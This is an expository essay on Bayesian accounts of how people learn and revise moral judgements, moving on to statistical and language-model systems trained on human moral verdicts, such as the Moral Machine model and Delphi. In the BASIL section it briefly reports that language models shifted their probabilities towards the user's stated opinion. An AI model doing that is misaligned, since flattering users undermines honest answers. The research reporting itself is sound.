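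Suppose a friend tells the shopper that the theft was wrong, and she thinks he would say so with probability 0.8 if it was wrong and 0.2 if it wasn't. His opinion multiplies her odds that it was wrong by a factor of 4, which raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.8. A friend with poorer judgement, whose factor is 2, would raise it only to 0.67. If she had started at 0.05, the first friend would have moved her to 0.17, so the same evidence shifts a firm opinion less. The order in which she hears from her friends makes no difference if each factor is fixed. If she learns nothing new, her credence should not change.

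### Learning a rule from a few examples

Children pick up fine moral distinctions with very little teaching. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir point out in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) that parents rarely explain moral rules to young children, and mostly say "no!" or "don't!" when they mention them at all. Yet people come to think, for instance, that many rules forbid causing something but not allowing it to happen. Psychologists have tended to explain such distinctions by emotion, as Greene does, or by an innate moral grammar, as Mikhail does. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose instead that people could infer the distinctions from examples, using the "size principle", which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words.

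Suppose a girl is working out her father's rule about toys on the stairs. A narrow rule would forbid putting them there, which she can do in 4 ways. A broad rule would also forbid leaving a toy where someone else dropped it, which adds 4 more ways to offend. She hears her father scold people three times, always for putting a toy there. If each scolding is a random pick from the offences the real rule covers, those three examples have a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)³ = 1/512 under the broad one. The examples fit both rules but favour the narrow one by 8 to 1, so if she began with no preference, she should now be 89 per cent confident of it. (If her father never picks the same offence twice, the ratio is 14 to 1.) If leaving toys there were also an offence, it would be a bit odd that nobody had got into trouble for it.

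The calculation depends on how the examples are chosen. If the girl picks three acts herself and asks her father whether each is allowed, both rules predict the same three answers, so she learns nothing about which rule is right. The size principle applies only if the learner thinks the examples come from the set of offences.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) describe an earlier finding by Nichols and his co-authors. After seeing a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. With the numbers above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so participants probably already expected a rule of that kind. This expectation could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols think people learn it, because most of the rules they meet are of that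 kind. They ran three studies to see whether experience could change it.

In the first study, participants learned either three rules against producing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those who learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that a new rule also forbade allowing an outcome. In the second study, three such rules had more effect than one, as they should if people treat each rule as further evidence. In the third study, participants who had read about laws that penalise accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too. People can therefore learn what sort of rule to expect, which makes it more plausible that they learned the original expectation. Someone who thinks that expectation is innate can reply that experience may adjust an innate bias as easily as a learned one.

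### Who the rule is for

Many rules apply only to some people. Partington and colleagues cite the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. One explanation is that people are tribal by nature and assume that any group's rules apply only within that group. Partington and colleagues wanted to know whether people could instead work out a rule's scope from examples.

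Researchers told 480 adults about an island of roughly 100 creatures, some called Hibbles and the others Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and said of them, "This is against the rule". That group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the island's creatures. Participants then decided whether other creatures with ribbons were breaking the rule. When the four came from a group that made up 20 per cent of the island, participants applied the rule to the other group 28 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 39 per cent when the groups were equal, and to 48 per cent when the four came from a group that made up 80 per cent. The group names were the same throughout, so an automatic tribal bias triggered by the names can't explain the difference.

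The size principle predicts the direction of the effect but not its magnitude. On the island where the group was smallest, it included about 7 of the 35 ribbon-wearers. If the rule covered all 35, the probability that four random offenders would all come from that group would be about (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. An unbiased learner should therefore have been almost certain of the narrow rule.

| Group's share of the island | Support for the narrow rule | Credence in it, starting from 0.5 | Answers that fitted only the narrow rule |
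|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 99.8% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 94% | 45% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 71% | 43% |

Partington and colleagues also found that people inferred broad rules more often than their Bayesian model predicted with no initial preference, and they suggest that people may be biased towards inclusive rules. But a bias that everyone shared couldn't produce these figures. The prior odds would have to favour the broad rule by more than 500 to 1 to bring 625 to 1 down to roughly even, and then hardly anyone should have given the narrow answer when the group was large. Participants may have started with very different expectations, or many may not have thought of the four creatures in the video as a random sample. In a second study, with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took group size into account but five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everybody, so neither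 study suggests that people start out tribal.

These experiments examine how people learn what a rule says, which is a factual matter. Someone could become certain that the islanders forbid Glerks to wear ribbons and still think the rule absurd. An anthropologist can establish exactly whom the Mbuti may rob without judging whether robbing villagers is wrong. A child probably does tend to assume that her father's rules are right. If so, she acquires a moral belief along with the factual one, but the size principle explains only the factual belief.

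### Agreement as evidence

Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, asked how people decide whether a moral claim is true for everyone or only relative to something, such as a culture. Wide agreement could be evidence that it is true for everyone. If there is one right answer and people are reasonably good at finding it, most of them should agree, but so much agreement would be more surprising if the right answer varied. Suppose the probability of near-unanimity is 0.6 if there is one right answer and 0.2 if the answer varies. Learning that nearly everyone agrees should then triple the odds that the claim is true for everyone.

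In several experiments, Ayars and Nichols found that people do use consensus in this way. They also found that participants who denied that a claim was universally true usually held a mild relativism, on which very unusual positions are still mistaken.

People can agree for reasons that have little to do with truth, such as having gone to the same schools, and a Bayesian should discount such agreement. Participants may also have misunderstood the questions. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most people don't interpret such questions as researchers intend. Someone asked "is this true for everyone?" might reasonably take it to mean "does everyone think so?", and then consensus would affect her answer without serving as evidence for the moral claim.

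Reputation may matter too. In one study in *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024), participants answered differently when trying to make a good impression on someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But their answers didn't change when the researchers merely told them that such a person would evaluate them, so reputation isn't yet a good rival explanation of the consensus results.

### What a punishment reveals

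In the spring of 2024, some universities broke up student protests and suspended the protesters. Some onlookers concluded that the students had behaved badly, while others concluded that university leaders were biased against the protesters. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) argue that both groups may have been reasoning correctly from different starting points.

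In a simplified version of their idea, an observer thinks a university's leaders are fair with probability 0.8 and biased with probability 0.2. Fair leaders punish wrong acts with probability 0.9 and harmless ones with probability 0.1, while biased leaders punish either with probability 0.9. If the observer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the protest was wrong, she should raise it to 0.78 when she hears about the suspensions, and her credence that the leaders are biased should rise from 0.2 to 0.31. A second observer, who has the same initial view of the leaders but a credence of only 0.1 that the protest was wrong, should raise that credence to 0.28 and his credence that the leaders are biased to 0.56. Both apply the same rule to the same news, but because he started out more confident that the protest was harmless, he should revise his view of the leaders more than his view of the protest.

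In the full model, the observer assumes that an authority chooses a punishment by adding up three things:

value of a punishment = attitude to the target × effect on the target + concern for justice × proportionality + selfishness × own gain or loss,

with constants to put the three on a common scale. Proportionality is highest when the harm done to the target matches the wrongness of the act. The observer also assumes that the authority usually picks an option with a high value. From the choice, she works backwards by Bayes' rule to four unknowns at once, which are the authority's bias, concern for justice and selfishness, and how wrong the act was.

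Radkani and colleagues invented societies in which, for example, an authority called Paji catches someone called Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of his "jats". Participants gave their opinions on seven-point scales before learning what Paji did, and again after each of the three possible responses. In the first study, with 358 people, some participants knew nothing about the act but had read that the authority cared about justice. Their ratings moved about 1.3 points further towards "wrong" after punishment than after no punishment. The difference was only about 0.7 points if the authority didn't particularly care about justice, and about 0.3 if the story had already said that the act was harmless. So a better source had more influence, and people with firmer priors moved less. Punishment also made the authority look much more just to participants who already thought the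 act was wrong, and less just to those who thought it harmless.

Two further studies, with 535 and 361 people, varied whether the authority was the target's friend or rival, and whether punishing the target was costly or profitable for the authority. When people were unsure whether an act was wrong, they learned more from a friend's decision to punish it, or a rival's decision to let it go, than from responses they expected. The researchers compared their model with simpler ones that predicted each opinion separately, using either the harm to the target alone or that harm plus the authority's own costs and benefits. They fixed all the models' parameters using data from the first study. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual changes of opinion, where 1 is perfect.

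| Opinion about | Bayesian model | Harm only | Harm and own costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The model did well at predicting new participants' answers in new situations, which is a demanding test, but its rivals were weak. They could not represent the idea that punishing a harmless act looks unjust and punishing a serious one looks just. A rule of thumb that included this idea, without any probabilities, might have done nearly as well. The figures are also for averages over many people. The researchers based the firmness of the priors on the spread of participants' answers, then adjusted that spread to fit the data. If everybody chose 5 out of 7, the model treated them as fairly sure, but people can agree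 on a number without being sure of it.

Radkani and colleagues also tested how people with different views respond to the same events. On four consecutive days, an authority harshly punished someone for daxing. Participants who first thought the act wrong ended up with nearly the same opinions as those who were unsure but trusted the authority. But participants who first thought it wrong and those who first thought it harmless were still 2 points apart on the act at the end, and were now 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice. The model had predicted both outcomes. So two groups can see the same evidence and still disagree about a moral question, or even find something new to disagree about, without either departing from Bayes' rule.

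"Wrong" is still ambiguous here. A participant who decides that daxing is wrong may mean that the imaginary society disapproves of it, which is all she could learn from what happened to Tudo's jats. Her rating also combines how sure she is with how serious she thinks the offence is.

### Learning how others voted

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses dilemmas much closer to ordinary life. They come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were at fault. One poster hadn't told their partner that they were a millionaire. The researchers took 135 of these dilemmas, with 54,827 verdicts from Reddit users, and asked 2,159 people to judge two dilemmas each. Participants said whether the poster was at fault and how confident they were. They then saw information about the Reddit users'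 verdicts, without the arguments, and answered again.

Chen and colleagues counted a judgement as weakened if the person switched sides or became less confident, and as strengthened if she kept her verdict and became more confident. They randomly assigned people to four groups, so differences between the groups show what the information caused. The second column leaves out people who were already as confident as the scale allowed.

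| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about others | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How divided people were | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing how others had voted tripled the rate at which judgements weakened, and it strengthened many others. Both effects make sense if people treat others' verdicts as evidence, because some participants learned that most people agreed with them and others that most people didn't.

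The results within each group fit this explanation, but they are associations. Among participants who saw only how divided people were, 27.3 per cent of judgements weakened when the participant was in the minority, compared with 7.9 per cent when she was in the majority. The researchers couldn't randomly assign participants to the minority, since their own verdicts determined whether they were in it, and people who give unusual verdicts may be more inclined to reconsider them anyway. Chen and colleagues controlled for initial confidence and some personality traits, which helps but doesn't replace random assignment.

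Even so, nearly three-quarters of the minority judgements didn't weaken at all. Suppose someone learns that 60 people out of 100 disagree with her. If each of them is right 55 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the split favours the majority by about 55 to 1, and she should abandon her verdict unless she was very sure of it. Most participants evidently didn't think of Reddit users this way. They may have suspected that the users copied one another, or that they were no better than chance at moral questions. One participant wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." A Bayesian can ignore a source she thinks is worthless. The researchers didn't measure how reliable participants thought the users were, so we can't tell whether participants moved too little.

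Chen and colleagues draw most attention to an asymmetry. When participants saw only how certain each side was, they tended to weaken their judgements less if their own side was more certain, and more if the other side was. When they also saw how many people were on each side, their own side's certainty was still associated with less weakening, but the other side's certainty had no clear association with it. The researchers think this could help well-founded minority views survive, but worry that it could also help people hold on to mistaken judgements.

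On the simplest Bayesian account, the asymmetry is an error. If confident people are more often right, their confidence should count equally whichever side they are on. But an observer can also use a person's verdict to judge how reliable he is, much as the second observer of the suspensions decided that the leaders were probably biased. Someone who is already fairly sure that the millionaire did nothing wrong may take a confident accusation as a sign that the accuser is a hothead. She would then have good reason to give confident opponents less weight than confident allies. Whether this excuses the actual participants depends on how sure they were initially. In a close case, where she was unsure of her own verdict, she would have little reason to think her opponents were hotheads.

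The evidence for the asymmetry is also thinner than the researchers' summary suggests. A clear association for one side and an unclear one for the other doesn't establish that the two differ. When participants in the minority saw both kinds of information, 18.1 per cent of their judgements weakened if their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 20.3 per cent weakened if it was less certain. That difference could easily be chance. If the asymmetry is real, it may not be specific to morality. Chen and colleagues compare it with a 2020 finding by Andreas Kappes and others that people respond more to another person's confidence when it supports what they already thought. People might revise moral and other opinions in much the same way without following Bayes' rule for either.

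### The order of the cases

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people, including professional philosophers, read moral dilemmas affects their verdicts. This appears to violate Bayes' rule.

Some order effects are compatible with the rule, though. Suppose Carla judges the switch case and then the footbridge case, while Dev judges the footbridge case first. When Carla gives her verdict on the switch, she hasn't yet thought about pushing anyone, but Dev has. He may have noticed that both acts kill one person to save five, which may have made him less happy about pulling the switch. Their verdicts on the switch can then differ because Dev had considered something Carla hadn't. A fair test would compare their opinions after both had considered both cases.

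Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) came close to such a test by also asking philosophers about general moral principles after they had judged all the cases. The philosophers' answers depended on the order in which they had read the cases, which is much harder to reconcile with Bayesian revision. Perhaps people treat their earlier verdicts as commitments and then look for principles to match. That would make them consistent in a way, but it would give whichever case came first an influence unrelated to its strength as evidence.

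### The same question a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people's moral opinions stay the same when they learn nothing new. They asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five, and to judge them again 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle.

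On average, 49 per cent of ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, so that the participant now favoured the opposite act. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points. They were most common (20 per cent) in a case about diverting poisonous gas and least common (8 per cent) in the transplant case. Just under half of participants never reversed a verdict, and most of the others did so in only one or two cases.

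Participants might have changed their answers because they spent the week thinking. Experiments that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite show that people sometimes change their minds when they meet a good counter-argument, or when they notice that a verdict conflicts with a principle they accept. To see whether this explained the changes, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third round. People who have changed their minds for a reason should usually stick to the new view, but those who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again. Participants who scored higher on tests of open-mindedness and reflection weren't consistently more likely to change their answers. Only 16 per cent said they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of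 the changes.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that reasons explain few of the changes, and add that people may not know why they changed their minds. They see a problem for philosophers who use such verdicts to test moral theories, since two incompatible verdicts on the same act can't both be right.

It is a smaller problem for the claim that people have moral credences. Suppose someone's credence never changes, but she gives her usual answer 92 per cent of the time and the opposite answer 8 per cent of the time. If asked twice, she will contradict herself about 15 per cent of the time, roughly as often as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants did. Even in Chen and colleagues' experiment, 5.3 per cent of judgements weakened within minutes among people who had learned nothing about anyone else's opinion.

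If reversals come from random variation in people's answers, they should be concentrated among people who were unsure to begin with. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't ask participants how confident they were, and recommend that future studies do so. Such a study should also ask the same people factual questions. If their answers about the population of Peru varied just as much from one week to the next, the instability would be evidence about how people fill in questionnaires much more than about morality.

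## Machines built on statistical models of human judgement

Moral verdicts vary between people and, to some extent, from week to week. An engineer can allow for this by having a machine learn how probable each verdict is. She describes each case as a list of numbers, picks an equation that turns the list into a probability for each verdict, called a choice probability, and adjusts the equation until it fits verdicts people have already given.

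### Who the car should spare

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model of this kind for the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people. In each of a session's 13 scenarios, the visitor chooses which of two groups survives by deciding whether the car should swerve or stay on course.

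The model first counts the features of the people each choice would save, such as how many are young, old, doctors, homeless or crossing on a red light. It multiplies each count by a weight, which represents how much a particular visitor cares about that feature, and adds up the results to get the utility u of the choice. The probability that the visitor swerves depends on the difference between the two utilities:

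U = u(swerve) − u(stay)

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)).

This is the logistic rule. If the two choices have equal utility, the probability of swerving is 0.5. It rises to 0.88 if the utility of swerving is 2 higher than the alternative, and falls to 0.12 if it is 2 lower.

In one of the site's scenarios, the car can stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a child and two adults. The weights below are invented.

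| Feature | Weight | Number saved by swerving | Number saved by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Young | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Old | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Utility | | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The difference is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, so a visitor with these weights will swerve with probability 0.12.

### Learning one person's weights from other people's

Thirteen answers are too few to work out 18 weights for each visitor from scratch, so the model also uses other people's answers. It treats each visitor's weights as a draw from a bell curve centred on the average weights of her group, which could be a country:

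individual weights ~ Normal(group weights, Σ).

Σ records how much members of the group differ in the weight they give each feature, and which weights tend to go together. For instance, someone who cares a lot about babies probably cares about pregnant women too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. The model infers the group's weights, Σ and everyone's individual weights together by Bayes' rule. Statisticians call it a hierarchical Bayesian model because it has one layer of unknowns for the group and another for its members.

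Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two types of visitor. Based on the rest of her country, a new visitor has a 0.8 probability of having the weights in the table and a 0.2 probability of counting only the number of lives. If she counts only lives, the two choices are equal and she has a 0.5 chance of swerving. Her forecast chance of swerving is therefore 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.20. If she then swerves, the probability that she counts only lives rises from 0.2 to 0.51, and the forecast for a similar case rises to 0.31. In a more uniform country, where only 2 per cent of people count only lives, the same answer would raise that probability from 0.02 to 0.08.

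Kim and colleagues tested the full model on data from 10,000 visitors. They drew samples of between 4 and 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. The predictions improved as the sample grew, except in a version that treated everyone as unrelated and so couldn't use one visitor's answers to help predict another's.

They also measured the "certainty" of a decision by how far the predicted probability was from 0.5, and found in 22,451 American answers that people took longer over decisions with low certainty. This suggests that the model tracks which choices people find hard. But this measure doesn't capture certitude, because the model should still give a probability of 0.5 for a visitor who is completely sure that the two outcomes are equally bad.

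### Whether moral weights follow a bell curve

The main published criticism of the model concerns its priors. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, asks why we should expect people's moral weights to cluster around a group average with few people far from it, and suspects that Kim and colleagues chose their priors for convenience. Their prior for correlations mildly favours weak correlations between weights, and their prior for differences between people favours small ones.

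Sivill rebuilt the model with data from a German study in which 201 people drove a virtual car towards various obstacles. It predicted 82 per cent of choices. Its predictions improved with a looser prior on correlations and with a prior that allowed larger differences between people. The best result, 85.5 per cent, came from adding each driver's answers to general questions, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. Because those answers gave the model new information about each driver, that last gain doesn't show that the original priors were wrong.

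Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested the bell-curve assumption with simulated visitors. When the visitors' weights came from lopsided distributions, a neural network trained on 2,000 visitors predicted new visitors' choices better than the Bayesian model did, even though it made no use of a new visitor's own earlier answers. The Bayesian model still always beat a model with no prior, which suggests that with eight answers per person, a roughly right assumption about the group is much better than none. The simulated visitors all chose by adding up weights and applying the logistic rule, so these results don't show whether real people do that.

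Kim and colleagues' tests also do not rule out other kinds of model. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) offers an alternative that can learn different preferences for different contexts and lets engineers constrain what it learns.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

A model can only learn from the features its designers include. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied a moral consideration that counting deaths and survivors would miss. In their main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. No harm follows if fewer than three people use it, but the fish will die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

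When nobody else was interested in the hook, 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When all the others would have liked to use it but had decided not to, only 44 per cent did. John's action and its results are the same in both versions. Levine and colleagues explain the difference by universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. In their model,

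P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β)).

U(0) is how well things go if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is how well they go if all n interested people use it. τ sets how much the difference between them matters, and β sets how lenient people are when there is no difference. Suppose U(0) is 0, and U(n) is 0 when only John is interested and −1 when everyone is. With τ = 1.4 and β = −1.15, the equation gives 0.76 and 0.44, which match the results. Two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results, so the researchers also varied the number of interested people and the point at which the fish would start to die out. Approval fell most sharply around that point wherever they set it.

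People might instead have taken the others' restraint as a sign of a norm against the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues told all participants that the others were committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use of the hook would harm the fish. John's use of it was acceptable to 51 per cent of participants when heavy use would harm the fish, and to 93 per cent when it wouldn't.

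This model uses the same logistic curve as the Moral Machine model, but it compares two imaginary worlds instead of two real outcomes. It also doesn't estimate separate weights for each person, although people differed a great deal. Of the participants who judged John's case with six different numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found his action acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The researchers fitted the equation only to the remaining 27 per cent. An approval rate of 44 per cent therefore mostly reflects disagreement between people, few of whom need have been unsure.

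### Three claims with the same number

Someone who attaches the number 0.7 to the supermarket theft could be making any of three claims:

- 70 per cent of people say it was wrong. This is a fact about a population, and a large enough survey could establish it.
- This person will say it was wrong with probability 0.7. This is a forecast about one person. It might rise to 0.95 if we learn that she owns a shop, though the share of the population stays at 70 per cent.
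- It was wrong, with credence 0.7. This is about the theft itself, and no survey could settle it, though a survey might be evidence.

The share of people who give a verdict can serve as the probability that a particular person would give it when we know nothing else about that person. Getting from that share to the probability that the verdict is correct requires an assumption about how reliable people are, as with the Reddit verdicts in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If 100 independent people are each right 55 per cent of the time, a split of 70 to 30 should raise a credence of 0.5 to above 0.999. If they are no better than chance, it should stay at 0.5. It would rise to 0.7 only if their accuracy had a particular value between 50 and 55 per cent.

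Training on majority labels blurs these claims further. If engineers train a machine on all 100 answers, its best output for "wrong" is a probability of 0.7. But engineers often replace the answers with the majority verdict before training. The best output is then 1, the same as for an act that all 100 people condemned. If a machine trained this way gives a new case 0.7, that number is instead an estimate of how likely most people are to call the act wrong. It could be 0.7 even for an act that everyone condemns, if the training data included few similar cases.

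### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a machine on such judgements is Delphi, a language model that went online in 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It handled context surprisingly well. For example, it classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

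The researchers describe Delphi as "descriptive", meaning that it predicts what people would say. They report that it predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then the leading general language model. "Correct" here means that Delphi matched the judgement in the dataset. If the dataset's labels record the majority's view, a perfect score on the theft would still mean disagreeing with 30 people in 100. The public sent the website over four million queries. Someone who types in a dilemma and reads "It's wrong" will naturally take this as a verdict on the act, and the answer doesn't show whether nearly everyone would agree with it or barely half.

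Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and has pervasive biases. They take their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics should start from common opinion but sometimes reject it when it conflicts with the requirements of justice. They present Delphi as only the first half of this method, since it has common opinion but nothing to correct it.

### Whether language models reflect human disagreement

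Researchers have since tried to keep the disagreement in the data. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used more than 250,000 annotations from nearly 700 people who marked the moral values expressed in texts. Their statistical model separates disagreement between people from uncertainty about how well a language model does in a given area. The language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. But recognising that a text appeals to loyalty is easier than deciding whether a disloyal act was wrong, and language models have done worse at reproducing people's verdicts.

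Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum, with 51,776 verdicts by its users. They put each dilemma to a model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" answers. If 60 per cent of people's verdicts and 85 per cent of the model's answers were "acceptable", the gap was 0.25. The gap averaged 0.25 for the best single models, all from OpenAI, and 0.28 for Anthropic's Claude models. Pooling the answers of several models reduced it to 0.22.

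The models did well when people largely agreed. When people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.3 for the pool and 0.34 for OpenAI's models, which often gave a dilemma the same answer nearly every time, usually "acceptable". With about 32 verdicts per dilemma, tossing a coin for each answer would have produced a gap of only around 0.1. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because they judged retellings of the posts, which a program had written so that the models wouldn't recognise the forum. The retellings may have left out some details that divided the original readers.

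The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of all those they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people. When Russo and colleagues prompted them with values that people often mention on the topic, the match with human verdicts improved by 64.3 per cent. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) also found that models' decisions about allocating scarce resources were close to people's in clear cases and far from them in contested ones.

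A model can reach the same moral verdict as people for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared people's and models' explanations for 500 moral judgements. The models often agreed with the majority, but they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, promises and what someone deserves. Such a model may well disagree with people in a new case where those reasons support different verdicts.

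### Whether the models' probabilities fit together

A machine could match human opinion closely and still assign probabilities that are inconsistent with each other. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do large language models rank moral values?* by having five language models choose the worse of two moral violations, drawn from seven categories such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They measured the probability of each answer at the model's first word. They used six sets of stories and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices across the five models.

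In 60 per cent of the sets, the more probable answers all fitted a single ranking of the seven violations, but in only 13 per cent did those answers also all have probabilities of 0.9 or above. In a further test, 22 per cent of the sets had probabilities that could have come from a mixture of rankings.

The mixture test matters most for anyone interested in credences. The shopper who gave a credence of 1/3 to each of three rankings would fail the single-ranking test, because the comparisons she thinks more likely form a cycle, but her credences are coherent. Conversely, if a model gives 0.9 to "A is worse than B" and 0.9 to "B is worse than C", any mixture of rankings that matches those answers must give at least 0.8 to "A is worse than C". A model that gives it 0.6 passes the single-ranking test but fails the mixture test. In 47 of the 60 sets, no assignment of credences to rankings could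 have produced the model's answers.

Reversing the order within each pair changed the model's ranking, or the way its answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the reversal moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second mildest in Grok's ranking. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking test and the mixture test. Those four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty mildest, much as people do. Averaging made the models look coherent, as it can for human participants who rate moral dilemmas. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and models that reason before answering might be more consistent.

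Other studies find that models' moral answers are unstable. Zhang (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, found that adding emotional but irrelevant pictures or stories could shift models' moral judgements by over 30 per cent, even in unambiguous cases. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models contradicted themselves from nearly 0 to 78 per cent of the time when reasoning within different ethical traditions.

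*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In the moral part of the study, a model estimated the probability that an action was moral, the probability of a further circumstance if the action was moral and if it wasn't, and the probability that the action was moral given that circumstance. The first three numbers determine what the fourth should be. Across this task and two non-moral ones, the typical error ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o mini to 0.45 for a small Mistral model. An error of 0.3 is like saying 0.5 when one's own numbers imply 0.8. The models also shifted towards the user's opinion, and most shifted more than when the same opinion came from a third person. Most of the models were small, and all are now old.

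Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a closer match to the additivity tests on people, though not on moral questions. They tested Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, on questions with three possible answers. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should have added up to 1, but the total was off by an average of 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities off the model's first word, and by 0.122 when the model stated them. Measured by its first word, the model rejected both the statement and the negation in 196 of 480 pairs. For Jev, a system built to output probabilities, the average error was 0.064, but its probabilities for the three answers added up to 1.14 on average. People's totals also exceed 1 when there are more than two options.

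Developers usually check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that the things it gives a probability of 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that models that looked well calibrated still gave lower confidence to logically easier questions 31 per cent of the time, and that common ways of improving calibration didn't fix such faults. Moral claims pose a deeper problem, because nobody has a list of which acts were really wrong. Engineers can calibrate a machine's forecasts of what people will say, but good calibration doesn't justify presenting those forecasts as the probability that an act is wrong.

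### Should a machine copy people?

People can more easily live with machines whose decisions they can anticipate. Kim and colleagues consider human moral values important for getting the public to adopt self-driving cars. Wiedeman and colleagues cite research showing that people dislike machines making moral decisions, and hope that people will trust machines more if the machines learn from them. That seems plausible, but neither group tested whether people trust a machine more when it copies them. One advantage of the Moral Machine model is that anybody can read its weights and object to them.

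There is also a democratic argument for copying people's judgements, even if they are wrong. If citizens disagree about whom a car should protect, following their views may be fairer than following the manufacturer's. The 70 per cent then counts as votes, not evidence. But the engineer still needs a rule for combining the votes, and Kim and colleagues leave that choice to others. Suppose three people's utility differences are +5, −1 and −1. The average is +1, so a car that uses average weights will probably swerve, although two of the three people lean towards staying.

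The most serious objection is that a model that faithfully copies human judgement also copies people's prejudices. The Moral Machine's features include "homeless", "criminal", "large" and "executive", and the model learns a weight for each, just as it does for "human". Sivill found that people in the German driving data gave more weight to children than to the elderly, which in many settings would count as age discrimination.

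A machine that copied human judgement would also copy its inconsistencies, and it isn't clear which of two conflicting judgements it should follow. Most participants in Cao and colleagues' final study treated a man as more likely than a woman to be the pilot, then criticised someone who reasoned in the same way. A machine trained on their estimates would make an inference that a machine trained on their criticism would condemn. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, participants reversed about one in seven of their verdicts within a week. Averaging over many people and occasions removes much of this noise, but it won't remove a bias that most people share. It can also hide incoherence, as it did with the language models that looked coherent on average.

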